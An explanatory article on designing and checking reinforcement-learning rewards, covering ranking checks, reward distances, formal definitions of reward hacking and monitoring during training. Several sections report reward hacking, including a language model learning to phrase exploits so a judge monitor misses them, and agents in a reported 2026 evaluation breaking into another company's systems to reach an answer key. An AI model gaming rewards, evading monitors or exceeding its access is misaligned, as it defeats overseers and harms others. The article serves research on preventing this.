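A large crash penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. Early in training the agent crashes often, so its best choice is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves. They also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, which designers can use as a starting point for the ratio between safety and time.

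Comparing trajectories and calculating the accepted risk are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. The other six look for the following:

- Shaping that has no guarantee of preserving the best policy. Eight of the ten papers used shaping rewards, and none separated them from the reward for the actual goal.
- Loopholes. If a trained agent has a bad habit, the designer should check whether the reward encourages it. This is the only check on the list that needs a trained agent.
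- Missing outcomes. A reward that leaves out passengers' comfort can encourage harsh acceleration.
- Outcomes that count twice. A crash penalty and a penalty for repair costs both include the damage to the car.
- Tuning by trial and error, which can overfit the reward to one training program. All eight research groups that described their process had tuned their rewards this way.
- An incomplete description. Only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rules for ending an episode.

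The last four are warnings and do not prove that the reward is wrong.

### A score for the whole ranking

With more than a few trajectories, a single number helps the designer compare one version of the reward with the next. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*,

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number that are in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. For the table of five trajectories, it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

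The coefficient weights every pair equally. If the one wrong pair had been the intended path and the shortcut, the score would still have been 0.8, but the robot would skip the scan on every trip. The designer therefore has to check which pairs are wrong.

She should also compare only trajectories with the same starting state, because potential-based shaping can reorder trajectories that start in different places.

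The 2025 paper tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for the small grid with food and water. In every condition they could see video clips of 12 trajectories and an expert's ranking of them. The correct choice was the reward function whose trained agents did better on the task measure.

| Information about each reward function | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
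|---|---|---|
| The rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The expert's ranking actually came from the task measure, so it contained no human errors. The same measure determined which choice was correct. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient well when the ranking is reliable, but it doesn't show how well the coefficient works with a ranking made by a person.

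A follow-up from January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a person's judgments and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for LunarLander from scratch. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and marked which landing was better. All eleven practitioners saw 15 of these pairs, along with each trajectory's return under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient.

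Agents trained with these six participants' rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is barely statistically significant. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants who saw the coefficient reported a lower workload but still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

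The researchers also had a program learn the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient on 148 pairs of clips. Its rewards led to a success rate of 70%, compared with 100% for LunarLander's standard reward. So adjusting the weights directly to match a person's choices can still produce a worse reward than the standard one.

A fairly short list of trajectories can be enough. In the grid with food and water, the 2025 paper calculated the coefficient for 54 reward functions, first with 1,200 trajectories and then with smaller samples. The scores from all 1,200 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with the scores from 12 trajectories and 0.93 with the scores from 25. But people have to rank these trajectories, and 25 trajectories make 300 pairs.

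### Solving a small version of the task

If the designer can describe a small version of the task completely, a computer can find the best policy exactly, so she doesn't have to think of the right trajectories.

For the parcel robot, a state consists of its position, whether the parcel is scanned, whether the scanner is ready, and the number of steps left. With five positions and 100 step counts, there are 5 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 2,000 states. The program starts with the states that have one step left, where the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. For two steps left, it adds each action's reward to the already calculated value of the next state and picks the action with the highest total. It repeats this up to 100 steps. If moves can go wrong, it averages the values of the possible next states.

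A reward of 3 for calling staff puts all five trajectories in the designer's list in the right order. But the program finds a sixth with a higher return than any of them. The robot scans the same parcel 47 times and then delivers it on the last step, for a return of 10 + 47 × 0.25 − 100 × 0.1 = 11.75. The designer had thought of scanning until time ran out, but not of stopping just in time to deliver.

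To see how to fix this, she can *sweep* the step penalty, which means solving the task again for many values while the other rewards stay the same:

| Step penalty | Best course from the usual start |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Scan 47 times, then deliver |
| 0.125 to 0.85 | Scan once, then deliver |
| 0.85 to 1.5 | Deliver unscanned |
| Above 1.5 | Call staff at once |

Her penalty of 0.1 was slightly too small. She should also check the policy in other states, because a robot pushed to within one metre of the office skips the scan at any penalty above 0.47. A penalty of 0.3 works in both situations and leaves a good margin on either side.

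She can sweep the other rewards, the discount factor and the corridor length in the same way. But the limits depend on one another. For example, a scan bonus that is safe at one step penalty can be too large at another. If there are only a few weights, she can solve the task for every combination of values on a coarse grid.

An exact solution also helps explain results from trained agents. In the 2025 study of the coefficient, two reward functions for the grid with food and water differed only in one of their four rewards, which was 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Agents trained with the first scored 31.6 on average on the task measure, and those trained with the second scored 1.2. The difference may mean that the best policy changed, or only that it became harder to learn. The grid has just 64 combinations of position, hunger and thirst, so solving it exactly for values of that reward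 from 0 to 1.5 could quickly settle the question.

The researchers calculated the best possible policy on the grid for the task measure itself, and it scores about 96. Even the first reward function therefore led to much worse results than the task allows.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Sometimes the designer already has a reward function she trusts and wants to check a new one against it. For example, the new one may be a simpler version that is faster to calculate.

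Subtracting one reward function from another is a misleading way to compare them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying all rewards by a large positive number creates a large difference but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two reward functions with tiny rewards can also be nearly equal and still rank policies in opposite orders.

*Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids this problem. It has two steps. The first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

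R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward overall)

If a potential adds 5 to the score of state s, the reward for every move out of s drops by 5. The average reward for leaving s also drops by 5, so the two changes cancel. The changes also cancel for moves into s.

The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when ρ = 1, about 0.22 when ρ = 0.9, and 1 when ρ = −1.

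*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as ignoring scale, shaping and shift (adding the same number to every reward). But when episodes differ in length, a shift can change the best policy. Suppose the designer compares step penalties of 0.5 and 1 for the original parcel robot, using only moves made before the episode ends. EPIC gives a distance of 0, even though the robot should scan when the penalty is 0.5 and skip the scan when it is 1. To avoid this, the sample has to include steps after the episode ends, where the reward is 0.

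EPIC comes with a guarantee. If an agent follows the best policy for reward B instead of the best policy for reward A, the return it loses under A is at most

16K × ‖A‖ × distance/(1 − γ)

Here ‖A‖ measures the overall size of the rewards in A. K is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The bound on the loss approaches 0 as the distance does, but it can be far above the actual loss. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and a sample that covers all moves equally, K can be as high as 400, which makes the bound 640,000‖A‖ times the distance.

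*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averages can include moves that are impossible in the environment. The data used to learn a reward function contains no such moves, so the function's values for them are often inaccurate.

Skalse and colleagues' STARC metrics measure the distance between two reward functions using the environment's actual transition probabilities. In one simple version, the program chooses any fixed policy and calculates, for each reward function, how much better or worse each action is than that policy's average. It scales both sets of numbers to a standard size and measures the difference between them.

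This also removes differences that disappear when rewards are averaged over an action's possible outcomes. If a scan works 70% of the time, a reward of 1 for a successful scan and 0 for a failed one has the same expected value as a reward of 0.7 for every attempt, so STARC treats the two as equal. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when the only differences between them come from this averaging, positive scaling or potential-based shaping.

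A small STARC distance limits how much return an agent could lose by optimising the wrong reward, and a large one means a large loss is possible. Skalse and colleagues define this loss over all pairs of policies, not just the best ones, and show that EPIC's distance then gives neither guarantee. But a STARC distance applies to only one environment, and the designer has to know how that environment works. EPIC's distance doesn't depend on the environment's transition probabilities, so it may be more useful for a robot that will move to a new building.

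Both distances need a reference reward. Outside benchmarks, designers rarely have one they know is correct, and if they did, they could usually train the agent with it. *Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* suggests comparing several rewards learned with different methods or data, because a large group of similar ones is more likely to be right. But rewards learned from the same people's choices may share mistakes.

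### Missing trajectories and inconsistent rankings

A ranking can't reveal a fault in a trajectory that isn't on the list. In the boat race, a designer would have had to think of circling in the lagoon to include it. A designer can get a more varied list by recording agents partly trained with different rewards, as both studies of the coefficient did. This can reveal behaviour that nobody expected, but only if one of those agents finds it.

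An exact solution to a small version of the task covers every trajectory in the model, but not anything the designer left out. For example, the designer can't use a model without lava to check whether the robot would drive through lava, or a model with only one parcel to check what it would do with two.

The person's ranking can also be wrong. The coefficient can reach 1 only if the person's preferences are consistent, but somebody who compares many pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any reward function then gets at least one of these three pairs wrong, so its score on them can't be higher than 1/3. Simple mistakes also lower the score. If a person marks one pair in ten the wrong way round, a perfect reward scores 0.8, the same as the faulty reward in the table of five trajectories.

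*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* notes that people may easily tell very different trajectories apart but struggle with very similar ones. Yet the similar pairs are the most useful for setting reward sizes. If a scan adds 4 to the reward, the designer would surely accept two extra steps to get it and refuse thirty. These choices only place the step penalty between 0.13 and 2.

She can check that her answers are consistent by answering the same questions again on another day. If she always accepts seven extra steps and always refuses nine, but changes her mind about eight, any penalty between 0.44 and 0.57 fits the answers that stayed the same.

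## Checking the reward with a trained agent

Checks made before training cover only the trajectories a designer lists and the states she puts in her model, but an agent tries far more during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model for 400 rounds of 256 attempts, or about 102,000 in total. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw by accident, the flaw comes up about ten times in such a run, and training makes the behaviour more likely each time. A designer who reads 100 attempts beforehand has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

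Reading the reward function may also fail to reveal a flaw that depends on the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units. Some of these units had shields that grew back, so instead of destroying them, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. The same reward would not have had this loophole against enemies without shields. After the researchers closed the loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

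### When a reward is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the written reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward, which expresses exactly what the designer wants. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

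Switching from π to π′ then raises the written return and lowers the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* illustrates this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| True rewards for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Written rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
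| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen |

In this example, the robot always cleans the same rooms. If policies can include random choices, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. Suppose the true step penalty for the parcel robot in its original corridor is 0.5, but the designer writes 0.1:

| Policy | True return | Written return |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, then deliver | 6 | 9.2 |
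| Deliver unscanned | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Call staff at once | −5.5 | −5.1 |
| Scan and deliver 80% of the time, otherwise call staff | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The first three policies rank in the same order under both rewards, but the fourth ranks above delivering unscanned only under the written reward. For the mixture to match an unscanned delivery, the robot has to scan 87% of the time under the true reward and 76% under the written one. Any mixture between those two rates is better than an unscanned delivery under the written reward and worse under the true one.

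The paper uses this kind of argument to prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same is true over only the policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are almost free of random choices. For a finite set of policies, such as all those without random choices in a finite world, there are unhackable pairs that meet neither condition.

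The theorem doesn't show that training will go wrong. In the table, scanning then delivering is best under both rewards, so a robot that learns the optimal policy for the written reward does what the designer wants. The paper calls its definition "arguably too strict" and says a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies with a high true return and a low written return, which training is unlikely to reach.

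Later papers compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the best one for its repaired reward and a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a 2025 definition, which counts it as hacking when the written reward correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but optimising the written reward leads to a lower true return than the reference policy gets. A designer with an existing controller and a good task measure can test for this directly.

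Their method trains the agent against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the written one. In their own tests, it achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method. But its guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions of the reference policy, and an exploit may lie outside them.

### Stronger agents with worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each and measured the true return separately. Larger networks often earned a higher written return and a lower true one. The true return fell in five cases:

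| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Fall in true return |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Abrupt |
| Traffic control | Average speed replaced commuting time | Abrupt |
| Traffic control | Speed measured only near a junction | Abrupt |
| Epidemic response | Political cost left out | Abrupt |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaced the patient's costs | Gradual |

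In the second case, small networks learned to let cars merge onto a motorway, while large ones learned to stop them on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second but have to slow to 20 if another car joins them. The average speed of all 21 cars is then 20. If the other car stops on the slip road instead, the average is 500/21, or about 23.8, but that car never reaches its destination.

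A positive correlation between the two rewards did not prevent hacking. The correlation, measured over 30 trajectories per agent, was usually high, but it was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training. A designer who checks the correlation only at the start could be misled. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

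In later results, stronger agents didn't always hack more. When Yao and colleagues gave unequal rewards for refusing and answering, the largest model hacked less than half as often as the smallest. A stronger agent may be better at doing the task properly as well as at finding flaws in the reward.

Wong and colleagues tested how task difficulty affects reward hacking. Their model wrote computer programs, earning a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran. A flaw in the environment let the model hack the reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. On a hard problem set, where the model could solve 20% of problems before training, hacking took over in all ten unmonitored training runs. On an easy set, where it could solve 49%, hacking took over in six of ten runs and started 70 rounds later on average. With so few runs, the difference in how often hacking took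 over could be due to chance, but the delay is unlikely to be due to chance.

Group-relative training may explain part of this. If one attempt in a group of 16 exploits the flaw and the other 15 fail, its normalised score is about +3.9. If seven of those 15 instead solve the problem as intended, the exploit scores only +1, and training reinforces each intended solution equally.

The exploit earned 3.5 on both easy and hard problems, so the reward had the same fault even in the runs where hacking never took over. One good training run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe. If hacking takes over in 60% of runs, a designer who trains once has a 40% chance of missing the fault. With four runs, the chance is below 3%.

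Frontier models also pursue scores in ways their developers don't intend. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wong and colleagues write that the agents were trying to get the answer key, and mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation. The research organisation METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack happened during testing, so it doesn't prove that a faulty training reward was the cause.

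### A measure the agent never trains on

To notice when the return rises without the agent doing the task better, a designer needs a measure of task performance that training doesn't use. Leike and colleagues built such measures into *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds that includes a boat race and a tomato-watering task. Wong and colleagues used the share of problems the model solved with the flaw removed from the environment.

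The measure should be close to the designer's actual goal, even if that goal is achieved too rarely, or takes too many resources to measure, to serve as a reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that they can't learn from this goal alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Measuring the depth they reached would have shown that their scores were a poor guide to progress.

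People's judgments can also be a poor measure. In another case in the collection, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A contact sensor would have been a more independent check.

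A search over many rewards also optimises the task measure used to choose among them, so the designer needs a different measure for the final test.

### Reading the logs and the best runs

A single task measure can still miss a fault. With the parcel robot's earlier step penalty of 0.1 and bonus of 0.25 per scan, the best policy was to scan 47 times and deliver on the last step. If the task measure is the share of parcels scanned and delivered, this robot scores 100%. A log of each reward term and the episode length reveals the problem:

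| Behaviour | Delivery | Scan bonuses | Step penalties | Return | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan once, then deliver | 10 | 0.25 | −0.8 | 9.45 | 8 |
| Deliver unscanned | 6 | 0 | −0.3 | 5.70 | 3 |
| Scan 47 times, then deliver | 10 | 11.75 | −10 | 11.75 | 100 |

The designer meant the scan bonus as a small hint, but in the last row it is larger than the delivery reward. She can also compare each return with the 9.45 that the intended path earns. She should watch runs with higher returns first, because the robot has found a way to earn more reward than the intended path gives. The same comparison would have revealed the boat's unintended behavior in CoastRunners.

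Surprising behaviour can be correct. Dharna and colleagues also describe a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that was so unconventional that players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped the program win. AlphaGo's task measure was winning, so a strange move could score well only by helping it win. The highest-scoring humanoid policies in the earlier reward searches looked just as strange, but they flailed instead of walking.

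The designer should repeat these checks throughout training, because results can fall abruptly after being good for a long time. She should also watch some randomly chosen runs, since an exploit that earns less than the intended path won't appear among the highest-scoring runs.

### Monitoring during training

A *monitor* checks each attempt for signs of cheating during training. The training program can then penalise or discard suspicious attempts. Wong and colleagues tried two kinds: a *probe*, which reads the trained model's internal activity, and a larger language model, which judges the trained model's answers.

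The usual comparison of returns gives the accuracy a monitor needs. Suppose the monitor is right about a share a of attempts, makes its mistakes at random, and subtracts 3 from every attempt it flags. An exploit then returns 3.5 − 3a on average. If an honest attempt solves the problem with probability p, and its code always runs, it returns 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a). Honest work has the higher return if

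a > 1 − p/2

For a model that solves 35% of problems, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, an exploit returns 0.8 and an honest attempt returns 1.25, which matches Wong and colleagues' figures. For a model that solves only 20% of problems, 90% accuracy is not enough.

Real monitors don't make their mistakes at random, so the model can learn which exploits get past them. With simple penalties from a probe or a judge, most runs still ended in hacking. During training with the judge, the share of exploiting answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was more likely to miss such answers. Over three runs, the judge's accuracy on the model's answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%, so a new judge is only a partly independent check.

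Stronger penalties reduced hacking but increased the incentive to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers. When the program discarded attempts flagged by the probe, the model didn't learn to disguise its internal activity, though it could still exploit cases the probe already missed.

The researchers then combined several changes, such as more sensitive monitors, easier problems and a stronger judge. With these changes, the judge completely suppressed hacking in a task that rewarded detailed biographies, where the model had learned to invent facts. The improved probe reduced it by only 9%. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat. They tested one model with 4 billion parameters, and larger models may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways.

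### Treating the written reward as evidence

A monitor looks for bad behaviour in the training environment, but the reward may fail only somewhere new. The navigation robot, for example, had no instructions about lava because its designer hadn't expected any. *Inverse Reward Design* has the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, gathered in the environment she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

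P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The true return in training is the total true reward earned by the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means the robot assumes a more careful designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the written reward, the probability of each possible true reward. If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in training, the robot can't use the written reward to tell which is correct.

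Suppose each step costs 1. One route takes six steps, two of them through lava, and another takes ten steps around it. The training environment had no lava, so the robot considers three values equally likely:

| Reward per step in lava | Return through lava | Return around it |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 34 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −20 | −46 | −10 |

If the robot averages the three possibilities, the route through lava returns −6 and looks better than the route around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case return, which is the one around the lava.

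In small grids with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors had agreed in training but disagreed in the test. The results were worse when the robot first had to sort unfamiliar terrain into known types, because it could mistake lava for its target.

A robot that plans for the worst case would go around the unfamiliar terrain even if it were gold worth 20 per step. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the tested version considered only weighted sums of features. It has to solve many planning problems, which is slow in complex environments. It also assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern, whereas a real designer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

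### Finding environments that expose a bad reward

A program can ask the designer about unfamiliar situations before the robot meets them, instead of having the robot avoid them all. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) also treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward. Its program looks for the environment in which the designer's next revision would reveal the most about the true reward. The designer sees how the robot would behave there and corrects the reward if necessary.

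Suppose the program has to determine whether the parcel robot's step penalty should be 0.2 or 0.5, and a scan earns a reward of 4. In the usual corridor, where scanning takes five extra steps, the robot scans with either penalty. In a building where scanning takes 12 extra steps, the added penalty is 2.4 at 0.2 per step and 6 at 0.5, so the robot scans only with the smaller penalty. The program can therefore choose between the two by showing the designer this building and asking whether the robot should scan there.

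He and Dragan tested the program on a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and obstacles. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the program found better rewards in fewer rounds. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, it led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and staying on the road.

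Some of the most useful environments looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. In other environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which showed the experts that the reward was wrong. A search for rule violations alone would have missed these near-collisions because they broke none of the seven rules.

The method needs a simulator and a realistic supply of environments. It also has to plan a route for every pairing of candidate reward and environment, so 1,000 rewards and 100 environments require 100,000 plans per round. That is feasible for a simple car model, but not if each plan requires training an agent.

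### When the reward is right and the agent learns another goal

A correct reward can still lead to goal misgeneralisation, as it did with the shield-gathering agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the best-known example. An agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin in a video game, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

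Agents can also learn to value an intermediate step that never earned a reward. One agent earned rewards only for opening chests in mazes, and each chest required a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting the useless extra keys delayed its rewards and lowered its discounted return.

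The designer can usually tell these failures from a faulty reward by comparing the agent's return with its result on the task measure:

| Return | Task measure | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The reward or the environment allows a shortcut |
| Low | Low | The agent hasn't learned the task, or has learned another goal |
| High | High, but the behaviour looks wrong | Both the reward and the task measure miss something |

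An agent that runs past the coin earns 0 instead of 10, so the reward already ranks collecting the coin above missing it, and a larger reward for the coin would not help. Watching the agent shows whether it is stuck or skilfully heading for the wrong place.

The remedy is to vary the training environments so that pursuing the substitute goal doesn't always achieve the intended one. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 0.2 points per level on average. But a little variety isn't always enough. In another maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, the agent kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large.
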